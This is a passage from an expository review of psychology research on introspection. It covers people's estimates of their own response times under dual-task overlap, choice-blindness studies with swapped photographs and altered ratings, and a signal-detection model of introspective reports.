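| Overlap between a tone and a noisy sign | 366 | No reliable delay |
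| Overlap between a letter and its colour | 348 | 110 |

In the first four rows, people reported between about 50% and 60% of the real delay. They slightly overstated the effect of visual noise, one of the smallest delays in the table, but missed a delay seven times as long in the same experiment. The size of a delay therefore doesn't explain the blind spot. The blind spot also isn't always complete, since the students in Bratzke and Janczyk's study (last row) reported nearly a third of the delay from overlap.

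These people may not have been timing themselves. Like reporter C, who believed that clutter slows people down, they may have believed that switching is slow and given longer estimates whenever they had to switch. If so, their estimates should be longer on switch trials than on repeat trials that took just as long. But when Bratzke and Bryce tested people with digits and letters and took the real response time into account, neither the switch nor the number of letters had a detectable effect on the estimates. This is good evidence that people had some information about the time itself.

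The earlier experiments with digits gave less clear results. In two of three, people did give somewhat longer estimates on switch trials than their real times justified. In the first of these experiments, people with 600 ms to prepare for the next digit answered 46 ms faster than people with 50 ms, but estimated that they were 27 ms slower. That reversal was not statistically reliable in the averages, but it was when the researchers compared responses of similar real length. Perhaps people confused the longer pause before the digit with a slower response to it.

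People are also much better at judging a whole trial than its parts. In *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking*, Bratzke and Bryce (2022) had 16 people estimate their two response times in one half of the session and the total time from the first stimulus to the last response in the other half. In the invented example, this total is 900 ms with the long gap and 600 ms with the short one. Estimates of the total had an average correlation of 0.70 with the real totals and rose by 0.63 ms for each real millisecond. Estimates of the second response time had an average correlation of only 0.24 with the real times and rose by 0.19 ms per millisecond.

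Part of this difference comes from the task. The gap varied by 1,200 ms, so the totals varied much more than the second response times did, and large differences are easier to notice. Still, someone who can't say how long the second task took may be able to say quite well how long it took to finish both, and the total is probably what matters for planning a busy morning.

The same study shows that making one kind of estimate can distort another. Responses to the second stimulus were actually 255 ms slower at the shortest gap than at the longest. But people who had spent the first half of the session estimating totals thought they were 222 ms slower at the longest gap. Those who began with response times estimated almost no difference. The totals were in fact longer at long gaps, and people seem to have wrongly applied that pattern to their response times. Each order had only eight people,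 but a researcher who wants both estimates should probably collect them from different participants.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Marti and colleagues attribute the error to delayed conscious perception. In 2014, Bryce and Bratzke proposed that people judge how hard a task felt and assume that harder tasks take longer. The estimates would then resemble the explanations Nisbett and Wilson studied, which people infer from a usually sensible belief. In 2021, Bryce and Bratzke proposed that the error arises in memory, and that how well people can reconstruct a trial depends on which memory systems store its events.

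| Explanation | Estimated response time after gaps of 50 and 500 ms | What else should affect the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed perception | 300 and 400 | A longer first decision should make the second stimulus seem to appear later |
| Felt difficulty | The same, unless overlap makes the task feel harder | Anything that makes a task feel harder, even if it takes no longer |
| Memory | Depends on how well the person remembers the trial | The senses involved, and how much time there is to store the events |

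The 300 in the first row comes from the invented stages. If the sign becomes conscious only when the decision about the tone ends, at 300 ms, and the person presses the key at 600 ms, the response should seem to have taken 300 ms. Delayed perception therefore predicts that people will think overlap made them faster, not that their estimates will stay flat. Bryce and Bratzke confirmed that it predicts this by simulating 30,000 trials at each gap, and they note that neither of the original studies found this effect.

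One of Corallo and colleagues' results fits the delayed perception account better than the difficulty account. Making the second stimulus harder to perceive lengthened people's estimates only at long gaps. On the delayed perception account, people at short gaps would have finished perceiving the stimulus before they became conscious of it, so the extra time would fall outside their estimate. On the difficulty account, a stimulus that is hard to see should feel hard at any gap. When Bryce and Bratzke repeated this test, noise lengthened the estimates by 85 ms at the longest gap and 41 ms at the shortest, but that difference was too uncertain to favour either account.

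### When the second stimulus seems to appear

The case for delayed perception also rested on Marti and colleagues' finding that people judged simultaneous stimuli to be 250 ms apart. But Corallo and colleagues had seen a similar distortion in people who only estimated the gap, without doing either task. Bratzke, Bryce and Seifried-Dübon (2014), in *Distorted subjective reports of stimulus onsets under dual-task conditions*, suspected that people were avoiding the ends of the scale, which ran from 0 to 1,000 ms. This would raise estimates of short gaps and lower estimates of long ones. Marti and colleagues' participants did underestimate a 1,000 ms gap by about 500 ms.

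Bratzke and colleagues replaced the scale with a clock. A dot circled a clock face every 2.4 seconds while 20 people did the two tasks, and the second stimulus was a change in the dot's colour. Afterwards, people showed where the dot had been when each stimulus appeared. People placed the colour change 221 ms too late when the stimuli were simultaneous and 68 ms too late when the gap between them was longest. Another 20 people watched the same sequences without doing the tasks, and their corresponding errors were 74 and 29 ms.

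Two other results count against delayed perception, although this one looks like strong support for it. People also misplaced the tone, by 8 ms when the stimuli were simultaneous and by 171 ms at the longest gap, where nothing should have delayed their perception of it. And if people notice the colour change only after deciding about the tone, they should have placed the change later when they responded slowly to the tone. That link was weak (an average correlation of 0.08) and didn't fade at longer gaps as it should have. Their placement of the colour change correlated more closely with their response time to it, though still weakly (0.16).

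Bratzke and colleagues therefore suggested that people work out when the stimuli appeared partly from when they responded. In a second experiment, 40 people made both responses at once in half of the trials. This should not affect when the first decision ends, so delayed perception predicts no change in the reported times. But people placed the colour change 31 ms earlier in these trials than in trials with separate responses. The result counts against delayed perception but only weakly supports the alternative, because the shift was small compared with the change in the time between the two responses, which fell from 558 ms to 16 ms.

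### Replaying the trial to someone else

Part of the error may come from the difficulty of the timing itself. A person has to keep track of a sound, a sight and two movements, and then estimate two intervals that may overlap. In *Are participants' reports of their own reaction times reliable?*, Bryce and Bratzke (2017) replayed earlier participants' trials to 16 new people, who felt a vibration in the left or right hand whenever the original participant had pressed a key. Their only task was to estimate the intervals on the usual scale.

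The participants also did badly, reporting that both intervals grew longer as the gap grew, although the second became much shorter. Bryce and Bratzke think the participants may have timed the intervals between successive events, regardless of what the events were. This weakens every conclusion drawn from the scale, including those based on the flat estimates in the original studies, since people may fail to report a delay on it even when they have nothing else to do.

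The researchers then asked people to place four markers on a timeline to show when each stimulus and response had occurred. The method worked much better for people who only watched a replay. The real delay was 402 ms, and their markers showed a delay of 260 ms for the second response and none for the first. People who had done the tasks themselves still missed the delay. Their markers showed both responses as somewhat slower at short gaps, by similar amounts, but neither effect was statistically reliable.

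This in effect compared people doing the tasks with outside observers, and the observers did better. In Morris and colleagues' study, by contrast, the people making the choices knew more than those watching them. Here, doing the tasks seems to have made people miss information that a bystander could pick up.

The markers also provided no evidence that people had perceived the sign late. The sign's marker was not especially late at short gaps, and its position was unrelated to that of the marker for the response to the tone. People who had done the tasks tended to put the events in the right order but space them fairly evenly. Even spacing makes short gaps look too long and long gaps too short, as Marti and colleagues had found. Bryce and Bratzke suggest that people either never formed an accurate record of the trial or lost it before they could report it, and then reconstructed it from whatever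 else they knew.

Perception may still be delayed, even if the delay doesn't explain the estimates. Bryce and Bratzke mention brain recordings by Sébastien Marti, Mariano Sigman and Stanislas Dehaene in which late activity at the front of the brain came even later when the tasks overlapped. The three researchers take this activity as a sign that someone has become conscious of a stimulus.

### Judging time by difficulty

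To test their difficulty account, Bryce and Bratzke had people rate how hard each task was and estimate how long they took. When the tone came first, the results were mixed, because both the difficulty ratings and the real response times helped to predict the estimates. In a second experiment the sign came first, and the real delay in the second task was 602 ms. This time people did report being slower at short gaps, though by much less than the real delay. They also rated the second task as harder at short gaps and made mistakes in 6.6% of trials at the shortest gap, compared with 3.3% at the longest. Once the researchers included the ratings and the real times, knowing the gap no longer helped to predict the estimates.

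This fits the difficulty account, but people gave both ratings after the same trial, so one could have influenced the other. They may also have called a task hard because it seemed to take a long time. The account also doesn't explain why, in the same experiment, people reported being slower on the first task at short gaps, although they were not actually slower, made no more mistakes and didn't rate it as harder. Bratzke and Janczyk's result is harder to explain too, because their students reported 110 ms of the delay from overlap even though they made no more mistakes in the second task when the tasks overlapped. But the students didn't rate difficulty, so the overlap could have felt harder without causing mistakes.

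When people lack good information about how long they took to respond, they probably judge it partly by how hard the task felt. They may also use how long the trial lasted or what they learned from an earlier question. Such cues are often accurate. Hard tasks, for example, usually take longer. But difficulty misleads people when a delay comes from waiting, which takes time but no effort.

### Sounds and sights

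The strongest evidence against delayed perception came from experiments designed to test other factors. *The surprising role of stimulus modality in the dual-task introspective blind spot* (Bryce and Bratzke, 2021) reports six timeline experiments with 80 people. In three, a tone came before a visual stimulus, and people missed the delay. In the other three, the visual stimulus came first, and people correctly reported that overlap had slowed their second response more than their first.

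Delayed perception doesn't explain this difference, because a decision about a sign should block awareness as much as a decision about a tone. Bryce and Bratzke also tested the explanation more directly in one experiment by making the decision about the tone harder. This should have made the visual stimulus seem to appear later, but people placed its marker in about the same position as before.

Sorting experiments into "missed the delay" and "reported it" exaggerates the contrast, since one experiment can fall just short of statistical significance and another just pass it. A separate analysis of single trials, which avoids this problem, measured how closely the spacing of all four markers matched the real events. People were more accurate when the visual stimulus came first. When the tone came first, they were also more accurate if more time passed between the two middle events of the trial,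 but this interval made little difference when the visual stimulus came first.

Bryce and Bratzke therefore favour an explanation based on memory. They propose that separate memory systems for different senses can help people keep an accurate record of a trial, and that people need time to store events. This resembles Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report only what they attended to and still remember. It could also explain why people reported part of the delay in the 2014 experiment where the sign came first, which Bryce and Bratzke attributed to difficulty at the time.

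But they devised the memory account to explain the effect of the senses, so that effect can't also test it. They didn't control the extra time between events, so slower or more careful responding might explain the greater accuracy. Every trial also combined a sound with a sight, whereas Bratzke and Janczyk used a letter and its colour, both visual, and their students reported part of the delay. An experiment that used two sights, two sounds and both mixed orders, and set the time between events independently, would test the account much better.

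For now, a researcher who wants to correct people's estimates for the missing wait should measure the error with the same stimuli, order and response method. A correction measured with a tone followed by a sign would add back the whole delay. If it were applied to people who saw the sign first, it would count part of the delay twice.

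## Telling a failure to notice from a failure to speak up

The response-time experiments required people to give an estimate after every trial, but choice-blindness experiments leave it to them to speak up. A researcher secretly hands someone a photograph they didn't choose, asks why they chose it, and waits to see whether they object. Most people don't, and many explain a choice they never made. How strongly this suggests that people don't know why they choose things depends on whether those who said nothing missed the swap or noticed it and decided not to mention it.

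### The swapped photographs

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2005. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues later repeated the procedure, which they describe in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (2013). Each of 120 people looked at 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces and said which face in each pair was more attractive. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Three of those six times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead of the chosen one. People knew they would have to explain some of their choices, but nobody told them about the swaps.

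Participants could reveal that they had noticed a swap either immediately or in an interview at the end. Anyone who caught one swap became suspicious and tended to catch more, so the researchers also calculated detection rates that excluded swaps after a person's first detection.

| | All swaps | Without swaps after a first detection |
|---|---|---|
| Detected immediately | 13% | 8.2% |
| Detected immediately or later | 26% | 20.4% |

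On the stricter count, people never detected 79.6% of the swaps. They detected 36% of all swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, compared with 20% when they had two or five seconds. Whether the two faces looked alike made no significant difference.

The experiment improves on the stocking study because the experimenter knows, on every swapped trial, that the person picked the other face. In the stocking study, position changed only some shoppers' choices, so no one could tell which of their denials were false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, give the example of someone who says "I chose her because I love blondes" after choosing a dark-haired woman. We can tell that this report is false without comparing it with anyone else's. If the speaker believes it, it is also a confabulation, a sincere but false account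 that someone makes up without realizing it.

### Reasons for real and swapped choices

In the 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices. They recorded another 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. After removing those trials and some unusable recordings, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. They expected huge differences, since someone explaining a choice they never made should hesitate more, mention fewer details and sound less enthusiastic.

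The researchers compared explanations of real and swapped choices on more than 30 measures, including hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, nouns and pronouns. Only two measures showed a difference, and only when the experimenter had encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. Nouns made up 8.9% of people's words when they explained real choices and 7.8% when they explained swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Two differences of this size could easily arise by chance among so many comparisons, and neither appeared in the 2005 recordings. The same methods revealed more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were not simply too crude.

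Johansson and colleagues took this as a reason to suspect that explanations of real choices also contain a lot of confabulation. If people explained their real choices from memory and invented reasons for the swapped ones, the two sets should have differed. Their suspicion, if correct, would extend Nisbett and Wilson's claim to choices nobody has interfered with. But the researchers described it as a hypothesis to test, and told critics that their results showed only that people may sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decision.

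The caution was justified, because two explanations can use the same words and come from different sources. "She has lovely eyes" may be a memory when someone says it of one face and an invention when they say it of another. People also gave their reasons while looking at a photograph, and Petitmengin and colleagues suspect that they just described whichever face was in front of them. That would account for the similarity, and it would make both sets of explanations poor evidence about the choices. But it would show only that people hadn't tried to remember their real reasons, not that they were unable to.

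### An early objection

James Moore and Patrick Haggard, neuroscientists at University College London, objected in 2006 that people might suspect a swap but not want to tell the experimenter. They also doubted that people cared much which face was more attractive. Johansson and colleagues responded to this second objection with an experiment in a supermarket, where shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents and asked shoppers to sample their supposed choice again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were spicy cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected fewer than half.

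The Lund researchers said they had tested almost 500 people, and that many were utterly surprised to learn about the swaps. In the 2005 study, they asked participants who reported no swaps whether they would have noticed one, and 84% said yes. The researchers argued that this would be an odd answer from people who had noticed the swaps and kept quiet.

This is good evidence that few people realized the experimenter was cheating and hid that they knew. It is weaker evidence that few people thought the face looked wrong but decided they had misremembered it. They too would be surprised to hear about a card trick, and could sincerely say that they would have noticed one.

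### Half an hour of remembering

Petitmengin and colleagues thought people failed to detect the swaps because nobody had helped them remember their choice. They used the elicitation interview, a method developed by the French psychologist Pierre Vermersch. The interviewer asks the person to return to one particular moment and to see and hear it again. The interviewer asks how the person did something, never why, and avoids suggesting an answer. For example, when someone says they began with the right-hand face, the interviewer might ask which part of it they looked at first. If the person starts to justify the choice or talk about what they usually do, the interviewer brings them back to that moment.

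Thirty students took part, with three swaps planned for each. After one swap, the experimenter gave the student the photograph face down and interviewed them for 17 to 45 minutes before they turned it over. After the other two, the student saw the photograph immediately and explained their choice as in the original experiment.

| | With the interview (25 swaps) | Without it (48 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
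| Detected on seeing the photograph | 32% | 10% |
| Detected only later | 48% | 23% |
| Never detected | 20% | 67% |

Petitmengin and colleagues found an 80% detection rate, which is more fairly compared with the 33% of swaps that their own students detected without the interview. Their abstract instead compares it with the 79.6% of swaps that people missed in 2005, which makes the result look like an exact reversal. The improvement over 33% is still large, especially as people had to remember the faces for so much longer. But in 12 of the 20 detections, the student did not object on seeing the photograph and only later showed signs of having noticed, in some cases after hearing about the trick.

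The students may have detected more swaps because they remembered the faces better, without knowing any more about why they had chosen them. Petitmengin and colleagues themselves attribute the higher detection rate to the repeated requests to recall the pictures. They then argue that if people could still remember the faces after 40 minutes, their descriptions of how they chose must also rest on reliable memories. That doesn't follow, because a student only has to remember which face she chose to detect a swap. She could remember its earrings perfectly and still be wrong that she chose it because of them.

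The students' descriptions suggest that detection depended on visual memory. Some had compared features such as noses and hair, while others had gone by the feeling each face gave them. Of the eight immediate detections after an interview, seven came from students who had compared features, at least in part. All of the misses came from students who had gone by feeling. Yet Petitmengin and colleagues found most of the descriptions that preceded a miss detailed, rich and consistent. Either these descriptions were wrong despite their quality, or they were right and detecting the swap is not a good test of them. The numbers are small, and the students' strategies are known only from the interviews.

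For a better comparison, researchers could ask some people to keep picturing the two faces for half an hour, without asking how they had chosen. If these people detected as many swaps as people who were questioned, the questions about choosing would not have contributed to the improvement. To test the descriptions directly, Petitmengin and colleagues also suggest recording eye movements, which would show whether someone who says she looked at the left-hand face first did.

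The interview may also have made people more willing to speak up. The interviewer, who had done the card trick and knew which photograph was wrong, ended by inviting the student to mention anything else about the choice that came back on seeing the picture. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the interviewer had given no hints about the faces, but a transcript doesn't record facial expressions. They also think that the interview gave students more confidence in their own memories, while the ordinary procedure encouraged them to trust the experimenter. A student who would otherwise have blamed her own memory may therefore have said that the photograph was wrong.

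### Missed but not forgotten

If people missed swaps because they had forgotten their choice, they should be unable to say later what it was. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested this by altering ratings instead of swapping photographs. They asked 88 people to rate the likeability of 20 women's faces from 1 to 10. Two seconds after each rating, a computer showed it again with the face, and for half of the faces people typed their reasons for the rating. On three of these trials, the computer had changed the rating by three points, for example from 4 to 7 or from 8 to 5.

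People commented on 107 of the 264 changes, or 41%, and missed the other 59%. (Sagana and colleagues' abstract mistakenly gives 41% as the share missed.) After people had filled in some personality questionnaires, the researchers told them that the computer had altered some of their ratings and asked them to recall the original ones.

People recalled exactly the right number for 46% of the altered ratings, the same as for the unaltered ones. They gave the altered number as their own in only 2.7% of cases. Those who had missed a change were exactly right 43% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had detected it, but a gap that size could easily be chance. The changes did shift people's recalled ratings slightly toward the altered ones.

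So most people who missed a change still held their original opinion. They may have remembered the number, or they may have looked at the face and rated it again. Sagana and colleagues think they remembered it, partly because people who rated or chose again in other studies tended to move towards the false answer. In either case, someone could have known that she had found the face likeable without comparing this with the number on the screen.

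These results rule out forgetting as a full explanation, but they don't show whether people noticed the changes. Sagana and colleagues counted a change as detected only if someone typed a comment about it. They also used a questionnaire to find people who had noticed and said nothing, but participants found it so confusing that the researchers didn't use the answers.

### Noticed but not mentioned

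Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed two experiments to separate noticing from reporting. In the first, 41 people compared 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and picked the one they thought had done better in a photography contest. For eight of the pairs, the computer then displayed the photograph they had rejected. People looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice aloud. Meanwhile, an eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen when something surprises them.

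At the end, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed anything special about the experiment. They then revealed the swaps and asked whether people had noticed them and, if so, why they had said nothing. Finally, they handed out a sheet with all 30 pairs and asked people to mark the swapped ones. In the second experiment, 23 people did much the same with black-and-white photographs of women's faces, like those in the 2005 study.

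| | Colour photographs (328 swaps) | Faces (184 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported immediately | 56% | 60% |
| Marked on the sheet afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Marked afterwards, out of those not reported immediately | 115 of 138 | 20 of 68 |
| Neither reported nor marked | 7% | 26% |
| Pairs wrongly marked, per person | 0.7 | 1.9 |

With colour photographs, people found 6.8 of the swaps on average, whereas someone who marked eight of the 30 pairs at random would find about two. The ten people who had not mentioned any swaps during the experiment found 6.7 on average. On the first swap, before anyone had much reason to be suspicious, only 10 of the 41 people spoke up, but 31 marked it afterwards.

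Most of those who mentioned only some of the swaps said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the program had made a mistake. Of the ten who mentioned none, nine said they assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One person was visibly surprised by the first two swaps and said so, but then gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. Eight of the ten said they had justified the pictures on the screen. If they knew at the time that these weren't the pictures they had chosen, their explanations were false but weren't confabulations. A researcher who counted only objections would have classed all ten as choice blind.

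People gave their reasons for keeping quiet afterwards, mostly by picking from a list. These reasons are also reports about causes, so they deserve the same suspicion as the shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings. But some people had described their doubts before anyone prompted them. On the sixth swap, one person told the experimenter that they had sometimes thought they had chosen the other picture but hadn't been sure, and that this time they were very sure.

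### What people realise only afterwards

The debriefing makes the later answers harder to interpret. A participant who has just learned about the swaps may see which photograph in a pair she prefers, remember explaining the other one, and conclude that the computer must have swapped them. She would mark the pair correctly, though she had noticed nothing at the time. Grassi and colleagues accept that people may have inferred swaps this way. Sagana and colleagues' results make this more plausible, because their participants could often give their original rating of a face even when they had missed the change.

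The debriefing may also have affected what people said about themselves. In the experiment with faces, only 11 of the 20 people who answered the open question mentioned the swaps before the researchers revealed them, but afterwards all 22 who answered said they had noticed. Some had probably thought the swaps were part of the task and not worth mentioning, but others may not have wanted to admit they had been fooled. The 84% in the 2005 study who said they would have noticed a swap may have had the same motive. This is less of a worry with colour photographs, since 30 of the 41 people mentioned the swaps before the debriefing.

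The pupil measurements avoid this problem because they came before the debriefing. In both experiments, pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, and by about as much whether or not people mentioned the swap. This is good evidence that people registered the mismatch at some level, but it doesn't prove that they were aware of it, because pupils also widen with mental effort. The signal is also weak on any single trial. With colour photographs, Grassi and colleagues used it to classify 65.5% of trials correctly as swapped or ordinary, but they could not tell reported swaps from unreported ones.

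The swaps that people neither reported nor marked are the best candidates for real choice blindness, but the two experiments gave different results for them. With colour photographs, people's pupils did not reliably widen, but Grassi and colleagues had usable recordings of only 16 such trials. With faces, there were more of these trials, and the pupils did widen. People may have noticed those swaps and then forgotten which faces were involved, or their pupils may have reacted to a mismatch that the people themselves were never aware of.

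Forgetting is quite likely, because the sheet was a poor test of memory for faces. People later marked only 52.7% of the swaps that they had mentioned aloud, so they must have forgotten many of the swaps they had noticed. They also wrongly marked 8.7% of ordinary pairs. These figures allow a rough correction. If *n* is the share of unreported swaps that people noticed, then

0.527*n* + 0.087(1 − *n*) = 20/68

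and *n* is about 0.47, or 32 of the 68. For colour photographs, the same calculation gives about 96%. It assumes that people remember a swap equally well whether or not they mentioned it. If mentioning a swap makes it easier to remember, the true share is higher. If people worked out some of the swaps only after the debriefing, it is lower.

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of unreported noticing "conclusive", and it does seem to be for the claim that some people notice and say nothing, at least on a computer. But the share of silences this explains appears to depend heavily on the pictures, and strangers' faces are hard to remember. The reasons for silence may also differ when an experimenter does the swap by hand. A computer can easily display the wrong file, but someone handed the wrong photograph has to doubt either their memory or the experimenter's honesty. Grassi and colleagues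 think people in the card version may be even more reluctant to object, though they didn't test this.

### When people know that swaps are coming

The Lund group had evidence that some of the misses are real failures to notice. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Johansson, Hall and Philip Pärnamets, describes an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces and could press a button to reject a swapped one. Half knew in advance that there would be swaps and had been told to detect them. They still missed 24% of the swaps, while the other half missed 58%.

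The people who knew about the swaps had no reason to be polite or play along, so most of that 24% must be real failures to notice. The 34-point difference between the groups is harder to interpret. Some unwarned people may have noticed a swap and accepted it, but the warning probably also made the people who received it look more carefully.

Vogel also summarises a brain-imaging study of 57 people. Activity rose in regions associated with monitoring rewards and errors when they detected a swap, but no region became more active when they missed one. If they had noticed the missed swaps and kept quiet, we would expect some of the same activity, although brain scans can miss a weak response. The lack of activity is hard to reconcile with the pupil results. Accounts of an earlier pupil study by the Lund group also differ. Vogel writes that pupils hardly differed between undetected swaps and ordinary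 trials, while Grassi and colleagues write that they widened significantly. Both could be true if the difference was small but reliable.

Vogel's other evidence is that after people miss a swap, they become more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected when they see the pair again. This suggests they had come to believe they preferred it. But people who noticed the swap and had no strong preference might also have decided the other face was just as good. Some of Grassi and colleagues' participants said two pictures were so similar that they had just picked one.

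People can also object when nothing is wrong with the result. In another of Vogel's experiments, 80 people used a mouse to drag a cursor to the face they preferred. On some trials, the computer forced the cursor to the other face but also switched the faces' positions, so that people ended up with the face they wanted. They rejected it 59% of the time, and were very confident when they did. They seem to have judged which face they had chosen partly by where the cursor went, as people in the card experiments may judge it by the photograph in their hand.

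### Measuring each kind of silence

A researcher who counts only objections can't tell these possibilities apart, because each kind of silence needs its own measure.

| Why someone may say nothing | How to check | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| They don't remember what they chose | On some trials, ask which option they chose before they see it again | The question may put people on their guard |
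| They remember but don't make the comparison | Tell a second group that there will be swaps | The warning may also make people remember their choices better |
| They blame themselves or the computer | After each trial, ask how sure they are that this was their choice | People may start to expect mistakes |
| They think it is part of the experiment, or don't want to accuse anyone | Provide a button for reporting problems, and pay for correct reports | People may report problems that aren't there |
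| They have changed their mind | Ask them to choose again, and ask which option they chose the first time | They may not remember their first choice |

Ordinary trials should include the same questions, so that the researcher knows how often people claim a swap when there wasn't one. Before the debriefing, the researcher should ask an open question about anything odd and test whether people can tell which items were swapped. That test can ask people which option they chose in each pair, without mentioning swaps. Grassi and colleagues revealed the swaps first, so they can't separate what people had noticed from what they worked out after being told.

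## Modelling reports as readings of stronger and weaker mental states

Someone who says nothing about a swapped photograph may have had no sense that it was wrong, or only a faint sense that didn't seem worth mentioning. Similarly, a patient who tells a nurse that the pain has gone may feel nothing, or may feel a twinge too slight to call pain. Signal detection theory measures how well people can detect something separately from how readily they say they have. Engineers developed it to evaluate radar, and psychologists adopted it in the 1950s to study perception.

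### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose a researcher plays a faint tone on half the trials in an experiment, and after each trial a listener says whether there was one. If there was a tone, a yes is a hit and a no is a miss. If there wasn't, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection.

Activity in the listener's hearing system varies from moment to moment, even in silence, and a tone adds to it. The evidence for a tone therefore follows two overlapping bell curves, one for silent trials and one centred on a higher value for trials with a tone. The listener says yes whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold.

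Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half of the curve lies below the average, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) about −1, z(69%) about 0.5 and z(31%) about −0.5.

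Here are three invented listeners. The threshold column gives each listener's threshold as a distance from the midpoint between the two curves. A negative number means the listener says yes on less evidence.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Threshold | "Yes" answers that are right | "No" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 16% | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Ben | 69% | 31% | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
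| Cara | 84% | 50% | 1 − 0 = 1 | −0.5 | 63% | 76% |

Ana and Cara detect the same share of tones, but Cara also says "yes" to half of the silences. A researcher who counted only hits would miss this difference and think them equally good. Cara is no more sensitive than Ben, who would get exactly her figures if he lowered his threshold by half a standard deviation. Because her threshold is lower, her "yes" is less trustworthy than Ben's and her "no" is more trustworthy.

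Random error lowers d′ by making the curves overlap more, while a badly placed threshold produces systematic error. To separate the two, a researcher needs some trials where the thing to be reported is absent, because false alarms can only occur on those trials. The formula also assumes that both curves are equally wide. If they aren't, moving the threshold can change d′ even if the listener's hearing hasn't changed.

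In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) warn against treating d′ as what people perceive and the threshold as what they decide to say. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads on the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. If every line looks longer, people will answer "long" more often, both correctly and incorrectly. This shifts their measured threshold, even though the change was in how the lines looked.

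### Introspection as detection

In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Jorge Morales argues that people detect their own experiences much as they detect tones. He defines introspection as attending to a current conscious experience in order to judge it. He limits his account to sensory experiences such as pains, sights and mental images, so it doesn't cover reports about why someone chose a pair of stockings.

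Every such experience has some degree of intensity, which Morales calls mental strength. More intense experiences usually produce stronger introspective evidence, but the link is noisy, so the same pain can produce stronger evidence on one occasion than on another. The person then compares the evidence with a threshold.

His main example is toothache, which is very hard to miss when it is severe. An hour after taking strong painkillers, a man still has a mild pain, but he sincerely tells the dentist that the pain has gone. A woman with the same mild pain has had toothache before and knows that painkillers take hours to remove it completely. She needs less evidence to conclude that she is in pain, so she correctly says that it still hurts.

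Morales borrows the ideas of signal detection theory without its exact mathematics, but the figures in the table could describe this example. Ana's figures would fit reports of a fairly strong pain, Ben's a milder one, and Cara's the same mild pain in someone who expects it to last. That expectation will also tend to make the woman report pain after it has gone.

In Nisbett and Wilson's theory, a report comes entirely from a belief about causes. In this account, a belief only changes the threshold of evidence a person needs to make a report, so one report can depend on both privileged access and a theory. This makes the account hard to classify. Dołęga notes in *Models of introspection vs introspective devices* that it looks like a theory of direct access if we focus on the evidence, which comes from the experience itself, but like a theory of inference if we focus on how people set the threshold.

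### What optimists and sceptics each get right

Philosophers who consider introspection infallible tend to discuss vivid pains and patches of bright colour. Eric Schwitzgebel, a sceptic, complained that this "rigs the game", because it is hard to be badly mistaken about such experiences. Sceptics prefer harder cases, such as faint mental images. If d′ is high for strong experiences and low for weak ones, each side may be right about its own examples but wrong to generalise from them.

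Optimists have to concede more than this suggests, because on Morales' account someone could be in severe pain and judge that they weren't, though this would be rare. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker dismissed as nonsense the idea of a pain that its owner can't detect. Morales answers with a study in which patients with damage to the front of the brain did a visual task normally but were only half as efficient as usual at judging when they had got it right. So people can lose some ability to assess their own perception while the perception stays intact. This is rather indirect evidence about pain, however, since noticing that something hurts is different from judging whether an answer was correct.

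The account makes several predictions:

- People should report intense experiences more accurately than faint ones.
- Changing what people expect, or what a mistake costs them, should be able to raise or lower hits and false alarms together while leaving d′ alone.
- People can be hesitant and accurate, or confident and wrong, so a sceptic can't infer from people's hesitation that their reports are poor.

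In *Mental strength*, Morales (2023) argues that strong experiences weaken others that occur at the same time, which is why a vivid daydream can dull a pain. He therefore predicts that people with aphantasia, who report having no mental images, will get less pain relief from trying to picture something than vivid imagers do, even if they try just as hard.

Morales describes a frightened dental patient who yelps and reports intense pain, although the tooth is numb and the dentist hasn't touched it. He suggests that fear and the vibration of the instruments increased the evidence for pain, or that fear lowered the patient's threshold. It may not be possible to distinguish these explanations using hit and false alarm rates. If fear adds the same amount of evidence whether or not the patient is in pain, both rates rise exactly as they would if the threshold fell.

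The patient may also have been right. Morales thinks real pain is almost impossible without a working nerve. But he accepts that people can have intense pain in a limb they have lost, so it is unclear why fear couldn't cause real pain in a numb tooth.

### Measuring strength without relying on reports

To test whether people report strong experiences better than weak ones, a researcher has to know which experiences were strong before looking at the reports. If the only sign that a pain was weak is that the person missed it, the prediction can't fail.

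Morales replies that people can know their experiences differ in intensity even if they misjudge how intense each one is. Someone can be wrong about the exact brightness of several lamps and still see that some are brighter than others. This is a good reason to believe that experiences vary in strength, but researchers can't use it to work out how strong one patient's pain was on a particular morning.

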